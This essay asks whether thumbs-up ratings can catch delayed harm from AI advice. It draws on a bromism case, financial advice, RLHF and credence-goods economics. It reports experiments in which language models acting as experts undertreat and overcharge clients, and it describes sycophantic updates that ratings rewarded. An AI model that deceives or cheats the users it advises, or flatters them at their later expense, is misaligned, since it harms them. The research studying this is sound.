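# Detecting Delayed Harm from AI Advisers with Short-Term User Feedback

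## How advice can please now and harm later

Advice causes delayed harm when a person follows it and the damage appears only after they have judged the advice. The adviser may be a doctor, a financial planner or an AI system. Companies that run AI chatbots ask users to rate answers immediately, usually with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and use those ratings to compare versions of a chatbot and train new ones. If the ratings cannot detect delayed harm, a company could keep rewarding its chatbot for advice that later injures people or costs them money.

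### A case of bromide poisoning

A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric or medical history came to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. His doctors, Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025), report in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* that he at first denied taking any medicines or supplements. They found nothing wrong on physical examination, but a blood test showed a chloride level of 126 millimoles per litre, above the normal maximum of 108. Within a day he was seeing and hearing things that were not there. After he tried to escape, the doctors put him on an involuntary psychiatric hold and gave him an antipsychotic.

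The chloride reading was false. The hospital's instrument counts bromide, a close chemical relative, as chloride when there is enough of it in the blood. The lab report revealed the error because the negative ions outnumbered the positive ones by an implausible margin. With help from the poison control service, the doctors diagnosed bromide poisoning, or bromism, a condition common in the early twentieth century, when many over-the-counter remedies contained bromide salts. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, which Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* puts at roughly 230 times the normal range.

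As he recovered, the man said he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and noticed that everything he found was about cutting down on sodium. Having studied nutrition in college, he decided to experiment on himself by cutting out chloride instead. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. He also reported recent acne, fatigue, insomnia, slight unsteadiness and constant thirst, all consistent with bromism. He spent three weeks in hospital and was stable without medication two weeks after he left.

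ChatGPT's role in this is less certain than the headlines suggest. The doctors never saw the conversation. They infer from the dates that he used version 3.5 or 4.0, and they write that he had read there that bromide can replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". The chatbot may have told him to season his food with bromide, or it may have made a correct remark about chemistry that he then applied to his diet. When the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account plausible but doesn't show what he read. *Diagnostic dilemma* states as fact that the chatbot suggested the swap, which is more than the case report supports.

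### The timeline of advice

The case has five stages, and the order matters for everything that follows: recommendation, immediate rating, action, early result, late outcome.

The recommendation was whatever ChatGPT wrote about bromide. An immediate rating is a user's judgement during the conversation or just after it. There is no record that the man gave one, but he would have done so before buying or eating any bromide. He wanted a substitute for chloride and got one, so he seems to have had little reason to press thumbs-down. The action was using bromide in place of table salt for three months. The early result was a success by his own standard, because he had removed the chloride from his salt, but the late outcome was psychosis.

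The gap between the last two stages exists because bromide builds up slowly in the body. The toxicology reference from Skyscape, a publisher of medical handbooks, gives bromide a half-life of 9 to 12 days and says that half a gram to a gram a day may be enough to cause bromism. With a half-life of ten days, someone who takes the same dose every day eventually has about two weeks' worth in their body. They reach only about a fifth of that level by day three, and nine tenths after about five weeks. Meanwhile, the bromide replaces chloride and progressively impairs signaling between nerve cells. This harm is a hidden side effect, meaning that the user cannot see it while the advice appears to work.

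By the time the harm was obvious, the man blamed his neighbour for it. Paranoia is a symptom of bromism, so the poisoning had impaired the judgement he needed to identify its cause.

Harm from bad financial advice appears more slowly than harm from bromide. In *AI is giving people bad money advice* (Live Science, July 2026), the finance professor Pawan Jain imagines a 63-year-old retiree called Suzy, who asks a chatbot when to start drawing her state pension (Social Security, in the United States) and how to move her retirement savings to pay the least tax. The reply is calm and well organised. It tells her to claim now and how much to move, and it explains the reasoning. Suzy follows it without calling a financial planner. But the chatbot may have ignored that her spouse is younger and in poor health, which can reverse the answer about when to claim. Two years later, moving the savings may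 also raise her premiums for Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans.

Suzy would rate the advice within minutes, but the premium bill would come after two years. Other mistakes of this kind take longer to surface. Jain points out that a tax error may surface only at an audit, and a poor plan for spending down savings only when the stock market falls. Some mistakes never surface. For example, Suzy will not see the pension she would have drawn had she waited. Economists call services like this credence goods, because buyers cannot judge their quality reliably even after using them.

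Surveys do not solve this problem. WLRN's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (2026) reports that the data firm JD Power asked 4,000 people about their finances and found that 40% had used AI to help manage their money in the previous three months. More than a third of those users said it had helped them make smarter decisions, about the same share as for advice from a bank. Users can tell within three months whether a budget feels easier, but that is far too soon to know whether a pension decision was right. In another survey, which Jain cites, Pearl.com asked 2,000 American adults in 2025, and 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following financial advice from a chatbot. Jain thinks the true figure is probably higher, because people can report only the losses they have noticed. It could also be lower, because people may blame the chatbot for losses they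 would have made anyway. Pearl.com is a professional services platform, so it has some interest in the result.

### What counts as delayed harm

Plenty of advice turns out badly without causing delayed harm in the sense used here.

Immediate ratings are well suited to catching errors that users notice right away. If the man's substitute had tasted foul, he would have stopped at the first meal and could have gone back to press thumbs-down. Jain calls an obvious mistake the safe failure, because the user loses confidence and looks for help elsewhere.

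Bad luck is harder to separate from harmful advice. Suppose a planner tells a woman of forty to put her retirement savings into a broad mix of shares, and the market collapses in the year she retires. Her loss is real, and it comes decades after she rated the advice. Yet the advice may have been sound given what anyone could have known at the time, and most people who followed it may have done well. Advice is harmful if the people who follow it fare worse on average than they would have otherwise, and one person's result, good or bad, is not enough to show that.

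Taha Choukhmane, an economist at the MIT Sloan School of Management, and his colleagues tried to make that comparison by simulation. According to WLRN, they had 1,000 adults write requests for financial advice to an AI model, then simulated each person's finances over a lifetime with and without the advice. Overall, those who followed it ended up with more savings. The model did worse on complicated requests. Its advice to people who had lost their jobs included spending cuts that the researchers considered too harsh, and left out drawing on savings meant for such moments. It also suggested riskier moves to men than to women. The study is unpublished and its outcomes are simulated, but it is a reason not to assume that AI advice is harmful on the whole, even if it harms users with unusual problems.

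Users knowingly accept some of the later downsides of advice. David Kendrick, an IT manager in Ohio whom WLRN interviewed, asked ChatGPT whether to put more of a pay rise towards his debts or into a Roth IRA, a retirement account. ChatGPT suggested the IRA and he agreed. If he understood that the debt would keep accruing interest, he chose to accept that interest. But the user has to know about the particular downside. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that when reporters asked OpenAI about the bromide case, a spokesperson pointed to terms of use that tell people not to treat ChatGPT's output as a sole source. Clicking through those terms doesn't mean a user has agreed to risk hallucinations from bromide poisoning.

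Advice causes delayed harm when people who follow it end up worse off than they would otherwise have been, the damage appears only after the immediate rating, and they did not knowingly accept that damage.

### How developers collect and use ratings

Chatbot companies gather several kinds of feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side choices between two answers, and patterns of use. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company may train on the entire conversation around a rating, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that for its commercial products the company, which develops the Claude models, stores the whole conversation for up to five years. Anthropic also separates the feedback from the user's identity before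 using it and does not combine it with the user's other conversations. This protects privacy, but it also means that if the user describes what went wrong in a later conversation, that conversation would not be linked to the original thumbs-up.

Users rate few of a chatbot's answers, and their ratings are not spread evenly through a conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that users of Meta's chatbot, who can attach a heart to a reply, do so for about one message in a thousand. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes how one team improves a chatbot already in public use, reports that people tend to skip the rating when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and to give a thumbs-up to the final concrete answer or the goodbye.

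Developers use the ratings in A/B tests, where they assign users at random to one of two versions of a chatbot and compare how each version scores. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference in scores must come from the versions themselves. Meta ran such a test with three versions, each on at least a million prompts. The version trained hardest to attract hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, a rise from about 1 heart per thousand messages to 1.28. These tests compare versions reliably, but only on what the developer measures. In OpenAI's tests, an update to its GPT-4o model did better on ratings, preferences and usage, but the company withdrew it within days as sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with users and flatter them.

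Ratings also go into training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. The developer uses their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*. A standard formula ties the scores to the choices:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, people are equally likely to prefer either one. If A scores one point higher, people prefer it about 73% of the time. The developer then has the chatbot write many answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Usually, paid annotators compare the answers using written guidelines. They judge replies to other people's questions and never act on them, so they don't experience any later outcome.

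Han and colleagues replaced part of this with signals from real users. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart, and added its score to separate scores for helpfulness and safety. Other teams are more cautious. *CharacterFlywheel*, for example, uses its models of user clicks only as an extra score when ranking candidate answers, because they proved unfit to optimise directly.

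Han and colleagues found that users who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to still be using the chatbot between days 8 and 14, and they treat this as evidence of long-term satisfaction. The second week may well be long-term for a product team, but it may be too soon to detect harm from advice. A man on a bromide diet would still have had more than two months of the diet left on day 14.

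### The argument

Several recent papers argue that current training methods are too short-sighted. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), which names the problem, describes these methods as relying heavily on conversational ratings and pairwise comparisons while neglecting longer-term consequences. One practical reason, according to *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026), is that developers rarely measure longer-term outcomes, which are also hard to turn into training data. Training needs scores for a great many answers, but a pension decision, for example, yields one result per person after twenty years.

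Behind the worry is an argument with three premises:

1. The user gives the rating before the harm appears.
2. Until then, harmful advice looks no worse than sound advice.
3. When the harm appears, the user often cannot trace it to the advice.

Therefore, user ratings do not reveal delayed harm.

The premise about timing is not enough by itself, because a rating given before the harm could still predict it if the harmful answers seemed worse to users from the start. The premise about appearances rules this out. Suppose that one answer in a hundred is harmful, and that users give a thumbs-up to 80% of both the harmful and the sound answers. Among the answers with a thumbs-up, one in a hundred is still harmful, so the developer has learned nothing about harm from the clicks. The premise about tracing addresses another possible solution, asking users again later. It is also the most hedged of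 the three, since "often" allows that some users do make the connection, but the conclusion makes no exception for them.

The three premises do not establish a separate claim often made alongside this argument, that selecting advice by its ratings can make harm more common. If harmful and sound answers earned exactly the same ratings, choosing the best-rated ones would not change the share of harmful answers. For the share to rise, harmful answers have to please people more than sound ones do, perhaps because they reassure or leave out an unwelcome drawback. Suppose one answer in ten is harmful, and users approve of 80% of the harmful answers but only 60% of the sound ones. If a developer keeps only the approved answers, about 13% of them will be harmful. If each new version of the chatbot reproduces the mix that survived the last selection, and the approval rates stay the same, the share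 reaches about two thirds after ten rounds. In this situation, approved answers are more likely to cause delayed harm than rejected ones, so a developer who takes approval as a sign of quality will misinterpret the ratings.

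## Credence goods: services whose quality the buyer cannot judge

Suzy's pension advice is a credence good, which means the buyer may be unable to judge its quality even after using it. Phillip Nelson (1970) had earlier distinguished search goods from experience goods. Buyers can judge a search good, such as a coat, by inspecting it in the shop, but they can judge an experience good, such as wine, only by using it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni (1973) added credence goods as a third category. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, give car repairs, medical treatment and taxi rides in an unfamiliar city as examples.

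One service can have search, experience and credence attributes. Suzy can compare financial planners' fees and qualifications before hiring one. After an hour's meeting, she would know whether he explained things clearly and answered her questions, but she might never know whether she should have started her pension at 63. The planner's employer can use an immediate rating to learn whether he was clear, but can't tell whether a client clicked "satisfied" because the meeting was clear or because the advice was right.

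*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) points out that economists use the term "credence good" in two ways. Most of the research on experts concerns buyers who can see the result but don't know what they needed. For example, a car owner can see that the car runs again but cannot tell whether it needed a new engine or a small adjustment. Other economists apply the term to buyers who know what they want but cannot check that they got it, as with organic food. Advice that causes delayed harm doesn't fit neatly under either definition, because the user eventually sees the result, but not in time to rate it. For the man with bromism, the advice was a credence good for three months, then became closer to an experience good once his doctors had worked out what was wrong with him.

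### Three ways for an expert to cheat

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, a client has either a minor or a major problem and doesn't know which. A cheap treatment fixes only the minor problem, and an expensive one fixes both. The expert learns which problem the client has, chooses a treatment and charges for it. Afterwards the client can tell whether the problem is gone, but not whether a cheaper treatment would have worked.

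This gives the expert three ways to cheat:

- **Undertreatment:** the client has a major problem and gets the cheap treatment, which fails.
- **Overtreatment:** the client has a minor problem and gets the expensive treatment, which works but costs more than it needed to.
- **Overcharging:** the client gets the cheap treatment and pays for the expensive one.

There is some evidence that experts do these things. Dulleck and colleagues cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. This isn't proof of overtreatment, because doctors may differ from their patients in health as well as knowledge. Dulleck and colleagues also cite research from Japan, where many doctors sell the drugs they prescribe. It found that prescriptions responded to the profit on each drug, even after accounting for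 patients' health.

Economists focus on two rules that limit cheating. Under liability, the expert must provide a treatment that solves the problem. A warranty has roughly this effect. Under verifiability, the client can see which treatment the expert provided, so the expert can charge only for that one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's example is the old advice to ask a mechanic to put the replaced part in the boot.

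To see what each rule does, suppose a cure is worth 10 points to the client. The cheap treatment costs the expert 2 points to provide and the expensive one costs 6, and the expert has posted prices of 6 and 8. Half of all clients have a major problem, and anyone who stays out of the market gets 1.6 points. These numbers come from a laboratory experiment by Dulleck and colleagues, except for the prices, which the experts in the experiment chose themselves.

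| Client's problem | What the expert does | Expert earns | Client earns | Allowed under liability? | Allowed under verifiability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Expensive treatment, charges 8 (honest) | 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Major | Cheap treatment, charges 6 (undertreatment) | 4 | −6 | No | Yes |
| Major | Cheap treatment, charges 8 (undertreatment and overcharging) | 6 | −8 | No | No |
| Minor | Cheap treatment, charges 6 (honest) | 4 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
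| Minor | Expensive treatment, charges 8 (overtreatment) | 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Minor | Cheap treatment, charges 8 (overcharging) | 6 | 2 | Yes | No |

With neither rule, the expert earns most by giving everyone the cheap treatment and charging everyone 8 points. Half the clients then lose 8 points and half gain 2, an average loss of 3. A client who expects this declines to trade and takes the 1.6 points instead.

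Liability removes undertreatment. The expert still overcharges clients with minor problems, because that pays 6 instead of 4, but every client is cured and ends up 2 points ahead. Overtreatment is still allowed, but the expert has no reason to do it, because the expert can charge for the expensive treatment without providing it.

Verifiability prevents only overcharging. The expert now earns a profit of 4 points on the cheap treatment and 2 on the expensive one, and so gives everyone the cheap one. Clients lose 1 point on average. At prices of 3 and 8, the profits would be 1 and 2, and the expert would sell everyone the expensive treatment. At prices of 6 and 10, both treatments earn the expert 4 points, so the expert gains nothing by cheating, and the model assumes that the expert is then honest.

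That last case is why either rule should be enough in theory. Clients who understand the incentives will pay more to an expert whose prices remove the reason to cheat, so experts should choose such prices. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that the market eliminates fraud at no cost if clients are alike, it makes sense for the same expert to diagnose and treat, and either liability or verifiability holds.

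### Testing the rules in a laboratory

Dulleck and colleagues had 936 students play this game for money. The students played 16 rounds in groups of four experts and four clients. In each round the experts posted prices, the clients decided whether to hire an expert, and the experts learned which problem each of their clients had. Clients then saw how many points they had earned, from which they could tell whether the treatment had worked.

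The experiment used 16 versions of the game, one for each combination of including or omitting four features: liability, verifiability, reputation and competition. Reputation meant that clients could recognise experts they had dealt with before, and competition meant that they could compare four experts' prices and choose among them.

Liability greatly increased hiring and efficiency, while verifiability had little effect on either. In the versions without reputation or competition, clients hired an expert 45% of the time with neither rule, 50% with verifiability alone and 82% with liability alone. Efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the players achieved, was 18% with neither rule, 16% with verifiability and 84% with liability.

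Verifiability failed because the experts didn't choose the prices that theory calls for. Only about 4% of their posted prices made both treatments equally profitable, while about 95% made the cheap treatment more profitable, and 60% of clients with a major problem got the cheap treatment. On average, clients would have done better never hiring anyone. Even with neither rule in force, though, 27% of experts gave the right treatment every time, which is more honesty than self-interest alone would explain.

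Reputation is the part of the experiment most like a rating, although clients could use only their own experience. With neither rule in force, reputation increased hiring from 45% to 63% and cut overcharging from 88% to 62%, but undertreatment stayed about the same, at 56% compared with 53%.

Competition without either rule lowered prices and increased hiring to 73%, but 73% of clients with major problems were undertreated. When competition was combined with reputation, efficiency was still only 14%. With verifiability added, undertreatment was 36% and efficiency rose to 46%, but liability alone achieved much more.

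These clients found out about undertreatment at the end of the round, an advantage that users of AI advice often lack. In the versions without liability, reputation or competition, they hired an expert 57% of the time after a treatment that worked and only 32% after one that failed. Even this quick feedback didn't stop the cheating. If the failures had surfaced only after round 16, the clients could not have considered them when deciding whether to hire an expert.

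### Language models as experts

In two recent papers, language models play the same game. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, in one-round markets with four experts and four clients each.

When the model played all the roles, every client hired an expert if liability applied, and none did otherwise. The experts' behaviour depended heavily on the objective Erlei gave them. They cheated when they had no stated objective or were told to maximise their own payoff. With neither rule in force, they were mostly honest if he told them to care only about fairness, or to maximise the combined payoff of expert and client. Under liability, however, experts maximising the combined payoff overcharged 92% of the time. Overcharging moves points from client to expert without changing the total, so it did not conflict with their objective.

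Erlei then ran an experiment with people as the clients and a model instructed to maximise the expert's payoff. Clients knew they were dealing with an AI, but not what its instructions were. With neither rule in force, between 44% and 50% of clients hired the AI, depending on the data it had been given, compared with 66% who hired human experts. A group of four clients earned 7.4 points with human experts and at most 3.6 with the AI, less than the 6.4 they would have earned by staying out of the market. Experts represented by the AI earned more than human experts did. Under liability, clients hired the AI and the human experts equally often.

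One result fits poorly with the standard theory. Given data from the human games, the model set prices under verifiability that made both treatments equally profitable. People took this as a good sign and hired it more often, but it still undertreated them, even though it gained nothing by doing so.

In the last experiment, human experts could hand their decisions to the model, and in some versions they could also choose its objective. Most handed over. Of those who could choose an objective, a small majority picked one that took the client into account, and disclosing these choices changed the market. With neither rule in force, the share of clients hiring someone rose from 66% to 80%. The share choosing an AI that maximised its owner's payoff fell from 53% to 11%, while the share choosing one that maximised the combined payoff rose from 20% to 58%. The group's income rose from 52% to 74%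 of the maximum. (This is a more generous measure than efficiency in the 2011 experiment, which subtracts what people would earn by staying out, so the two sets of percentages are not comparable.)

But experts had a reason to keep the AI's objective secret, since they earned most when the AI was selfish and clients couldn't see its objective. The study's design also ensured that disclosures were true. Erlei warns that without regulation, every expert would claim to have a generous AI, so clients would learn nothing from the claim.

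In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) repeated the AI-only experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Without liability, single-round markets again mostly failed, but experts who maximised the combined payoff attracted clients with very low prices, often at a loss. Erlei and Meub also ran 16-round markets, all with competition, so that the AI clients could learn from experience. The table compares how often experts in those markets undertreated clients with major problems. The top row shows the results for Dulleck and colleagues' students.

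| Expert | Neither rule | Reputation only | Verifiability only | Verifiability and reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human students | 73% | 64% | 53% | 36% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated objective | 100% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1, maximise own payoff | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, care only about fairness | 2% | 5% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1, maximise combined payoff | 6% | 3% | 3% | 13% |

Among the students, undertreatment was lower where clients could identify experts or see the treatment. For GPT-5.1, the expert's objective affected undertreatment far more than either condition. The AI clients contributed to the problem by hiring any expert whose prices were low enough, with little regard for whether those prices gave the expert a reason to cheat. When self-interested experts could be identified by name, clients earned only about half of what they would have earned by staying out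 of the market, yet they kept returning.

The income figures in this paper call for some caution. If half the clients have major problems and everyone gets the cheap treatment, a market of eight players should earn at most about 12 points a round. Erlei and Meub report about 15 for self-interested experts without reputation, even though they undertreated practically every client with a major problem. Perhaps the simulations happened to include unusually many minor problems. That would not affect the undertreatment rates, which are based only on clients with major problems.

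The experiments in these two papers suggest that the same model can be almost always honest or almost never honest, depending on a sentence in its instructions that the client may not see. They don't show that chatbots cheat the people who ask them for advice. The researchers told the models to act as participants in a game, with the instruction "Find a strategy to play this game yourself and plan ahead". A model that plays to win under that instruction, even with no stated objective, may behave quite differently when someone asks it about table salt. Both models are also well behind the newest ones.

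### Does the model fit AI advice?

The standard model describes a paid expert who knows the truth and cheats. An AI adviser can differ on all three points.

An AI adviser may not know the truth. In the bromide case, ChatGPT may not have known that the man was planning to eat the bromide. Experts in the model, by contrast, diagnose every client correctly and at no cost. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention experts of differing ability in a footnote and set them aside because the problem isn't specific to credence goods, but it may be the main problem for AI advice. A client who gets the wrong treatment from an ignorant expert is as badly off as one who gets it from a dishonest expert, but changing the expert's profit margins will not correct ignorance.

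An AI adviser may also gain nothing from the treatment it recommends. OpenAI, for example, doesn't sell sodium bromide. A chatbot user on a flat monthly fee pays the same whatever the chatbot recommends, so the company can't overcharge for a particular piece of advice or profit directly from overtreatment. In this respect the user is safer than a patient whose doctor sells drugs. That would change if the company took commissions or sold advertising linked to its recommendations. But equal profits do not guarantee good treatment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet undertreated clients when it gained nothing by doing so, and in the 2011 experiment students who earned the same either way overtreated in 40% of cases under verifiability.

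Finally, an AI adviser's incentive may be user approval rather than the money that motivates a mechanic. Training on immediate ratings can reward a harmful answer as readily as a sound one, and the chatbot can mislead users without knowing it.

Bester and Dahm's *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* (2014) comes closer to this situation. In its model, the expert's pay can depend only on the client's own report of how things went, and a cheap treatment that fails delays the cure to a second period. If neither side minds waiting, a contract based on these reports can always give the best achievable result, but the more they discount the future, the fewer cases such a contract can handle. The client can at least see when the cheap treatment fails. In Jelnov's model, the treatment works at first and harms later, so the client lacks even that early sign.

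Several conclusions from the credence goods research still apply despite these differences, and the most useful is that seeing what the expert did is not enough to protect the client. AI advice is about as verifiable as a service can be, because the user can read and keep the whole text. But the man with bromism could have reread every word ChatGPT wrote to him and still not known that bromide builds up in the body. Users who can see the advice but have no protection if it fails are roughly in the position of the students who had verifiability without liability. The 60% undertreatment rate doesn't carry over, since it came from experts seeking profit, but users are exposed for the same reason those clients were.

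The finding on competition probably holds for chatbots too. Companies compete on what customers can compare, which here means price, speed and how pleasant the answers are to read. Competition could improve all of these without making pension advice any better.

Ratings can still help where results arrive quickly. Erlei cites a field experiment by Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter, published in 2023, in which online ratings improved outcomes in a market for repairs. A customer usually finds out fairly soon whether a repair has worked, and can warn the next customer. Suzy would post her warning two years after her chat, when the company may have already replaced the version of the chatbot she used.

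The idea that careful pricing can keep experts honest does not apply to a chatbot, which charges no separate price for each recommendation. The simple case for liability also fails. In the laboratory, the computer prevented experts from undertreating anyone, but no court can prevent undertreatment by an adviser who doesn't know what the right treatment is.

### Remedies when the damage appears late

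Balafoutas and Kerschbamer's review of research published since 2006 discusses liability, verifiability, reputation, competition and the separation of diagnosis from treatment. Separation already applies to most AI advice, since the company that runs the chatbot rarely sells the treatment. Liability, disclosure and certification remain promising remedies, but harm that appears late makes each harder to apply.

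**Liability.** Outside the laboratory, someone who has been harmed must make a liability claim, and Erlei and Meub note that negligence is often impossible to prove. In the worked example, an expert who gives a client with a major problem the cheap treatment and charges 8 points earns 6 points instead of 2, while the client ends up 10 points worse off than with honest treatment. If every victim won 10 points in compensation, the expert would lose by cheating. But if only one victim in ten can trace the harm and prove it, the expert expects to pay 1 point in compensation and still gains 3 by cheating. To deter cheating, the penalty would then have to exceed 40 points, or 65 if the expert pays ten years later and can earn 5% annual interest in the meantime.

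The same arithmetic applies to a company that doesn't cheat but saves 4 points per affected user by not checking its chatbot's advice. Liability cannot immediately give a chatbot knowledge it lacks, but a large enough penalty could make it worthwhile for the company to test the advice, have the chatbot ask more questions, or send the user to a professional.

For this to work, the time limit for claims would have to start when the user could reasonably discover the harm, not when they received the advice. Someone would also have to keep a record of the conversation. Anthropic stores rated conversations for up to five years, which would be long enough for Suzy's Medicare bill but not for a pension shortfall after twenty years. The court would need to know what a competent adviser would have said at the time, or companies would pay for losses caused by stock market crashes rather than bad advice.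 Evidence about everyone who followed the advice would often be more convincing than one user's story.

Erlei's results on telling clients what an AI is trying to achieve are encouraging, but the experts in his study could describe that objective accurately in one sentence. A developer can truthfully say that its chatbot is meant to help users, even if it trained the chatbot partly on what users liked within a minute of reading the answer. A useful disclosure would include what the developer rewarded in training, how long after the advice it measured the results, and whether anyone earns money from the recommendation. Someone independent would have to check these statements, since a company with something unfavorable to disclose has a strong reason to be vague.

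Even an honest account of the chatbot's objective wouldn't have saved the man with bromism if the chatbot didn't understand what he planned to do. He needed it to disclose the risks of the advice itself, namely that bromide is poisonous when eaten regularly and that the symptoms may take weeks to appear. But an adviser can disclose only the side effects that it or its developer knows about.

An independent body could test and certify AI advisers before people rely on them, so that users could look for a certificate instead of trying to judge the advice. That would turn part of a credence good into a search good. But the certifier has to judge advice whose results may be decades away. If it waits to see how people's pensions turn out, the chatbot it tested will no longer exist by the time it can issue a certificate.

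The practical alternative is to have specialists compare the chatbot's answers with what doctors, pharmacologists and pension experts already know about delayed outcomes. This could work well for bromide, whose dangers were familiar to doctors a century ago, but less well for new kinds of advice that nobody has followed for long. The certifier might pose as an ordinary user or get a second opinion on a sample of real conversations, and would have to repeat this after each significant change to the model. The certifier should give little weight to a high approval rating, because the certificate is meant to cover the part of the advice that users cannot judge.

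## A model of treatment that works at first and harms later

In the standard model of credence goods, a client who gets too little treatment can see that it failed. *Addictive Treatment* (Jelnov, 2025) considers an expert who can hide the failure until it is too late to affect her reputation. The main example is a doctor who cannot find a safe drug for a patient's pain, so she prescribes an extra dose of a less effective one. The pain goes away, but the patient may become addicted. Fraudulent investment schemes can follow the same pattern, often paying small investors well at first.

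### Two rounds with an expert

In each of two rounds, the client decides whether to pay a fixed price to see the expert. If he stays away, neither gains anything and the game ends. The expert knows whether she is competent, but the client knows only what share of experts are competent.

In Jelnov's numerical example, 40% of experts are competent, and their treatment works 90% of the time. An incompetent expert who honestly does her best succeeds only 15% of the time. A successful treatment is worth 3.5 to the client, and a failed one gives him nothing for his money.

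An incompetent expert can also cheat by prescribing something that always seems to work. The client then gets the full benefit of 3.5 in the first round. If he returns, he receives the same treatment and suffers damage of 0.7, which he discovers only after the second round, when he has no decisions left to make. Honest experts also repeat their treatment, even if it failed. Jelnov explains that experts find it easier to claim that the treatment needs more time than to admit a mistake.

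Jelnov points out that this service is neither quite an experience good nor a credence good. A competent expert sells an experience good, but a cheat sells a credence good, because the client cannot tell whether an apparent success conceals damage. The client doesn't know which he has bought, so although he can recognise a failure, he cannot be sure that an apparent success is real.

### How success can be bad news

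Suppose 100 clients each visit a different expert. Forty of the experts are competent, and 36 of their treatments work. The other 60 are incompetent, and if they are all honest, 9 of their treatments work. Competent experts account for 36 of the 45 successes, so a client whose treatment worked should be 80% confident that his expert is competent. They account for only 4 of the 55 failures, so a client whose treatment failed should be about 7% confident.

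If every incompetent expert cheats, all 60 of their treatments seem to work, which brings the total to 96 successes. Only 36 of those come from competent experts, so a success now lowers the client's confidence that his expert is competent from 40% to 37.5%. The only failures are the 4 from competent experts, so a failure raises it to 100%.

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. If *s* is the share of incompetent experts' treatments that seem to work, then:

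P(competent, given success) = (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × *s*)

In both cases the client sees a treatment that seems to have worked, but *s* is 0.15 when incompetent experts are honest and 1 when they all cheat. Success lowers the client's confidence in the expert only if *s* is above 0.9, the success rate of competent experts, which requires more than 88% of incompetent experts to cheat. If half of them cheat, success still raises the client's confidence, but only to 51%, compared with 80% if they are all honest. So a good rating is evidence against an adviser only where bad advisers get good ratings more often than good advisers do, though it becomes less informative long before that point.

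### Why cheating can increase trade

Jelnov finds that clients may be more willing to return when they know that incompetent experts cheat. The table shows the average value of a second visit to a client, before subtracting the price.

| Incompetent experts | First treatment | Confidence that the expert is competent | Value of a second visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | Worked | 80% | 2.63 |
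| All honest | Failed | 7% | 0.72 |
| All cheat | Seemed to work | 37.5% | 0.74 |
| All cheat | Failed | 100% | 3.15 |

At a price of 0.73, a client facing honest experts returns after a success but not after a failure. If incompetent experts cheat, he returns either way. He returns after a failure because he then knows his expert is competent and was unlucky. After a success, he has a 37.5% chance of a good expert and a 62.5% chance of damage, so returning is worth, on average, just over 0.01 more than the price. This extra trade occurs only at prices between about 0.716 and 0.744.

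Most of the extra trade that cheating creates is undesirable. All 100 clients return when experts cheat, compared with 45 when experts are honest. Of the 55 extra visits, 51 are to incompetent experts and only 4 are to competent experts who were unlucky, whom cheating helps clients to identify.

The outcome is also unstable, which Jelnov's headline result doesn't convey. His solution is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. But, as Jelnov acknowledges, an expert gains nothing by cheating if clients will return after any result. An incompetent expert could prescribe honestly, fail 85% of the time, and have clients mistake her for a competent one. If cheating had even a slight downside, such as a guilty conscience or a small risk of being sued, incompetent experts would prefer honesty. Failure would then no longer prove competence, and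 the extra trade would disappear.

### Where the extra welfare comes from

Jelnov also shows that cheating can raise total welfare, the combined gains of client and expert. The price only moves money from client to expert, so welfare depends on the benefits and damage from treatment. At a price of 0.73, welfare averages 2.76 per client if incompetent experts are honest and 4.20 if they all cheat.

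Over 90% of this gain comes from the clients of incompetent experts. A client whose expert cheats gets 3.5 in the first round and loses 0.7 in the second, for a total of 2.8. With an honest incompetent expert, he would have got about 0.6 on average. Cheating leaves these clients better off, so this example does not count as delayed harm.

The welfare result therefore depends on counting the temporary relief at full value. That may be reasonable for a painkiller, because a week without pain is a real benefit even if the drug does harm later, but it is less reasonable for a fraudulent investment whose early profits are fictitious. If the apparent success is worth nothing to the client, welfare with cheating falls to 2.10, below the level with honest experts.

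### Larger damage

If the damage rises from 0.7 to 0.75 and nothing else changes, no price can meet both conditions for the extra trade. The price must be high enough that a client does not return after a failure when experts are honest, but low enough that a client who knows all incompetent experts cheat still returns after a success. Jelnov's example is therefore close to the limit of his result, although the limit is higher when more experts are competent.

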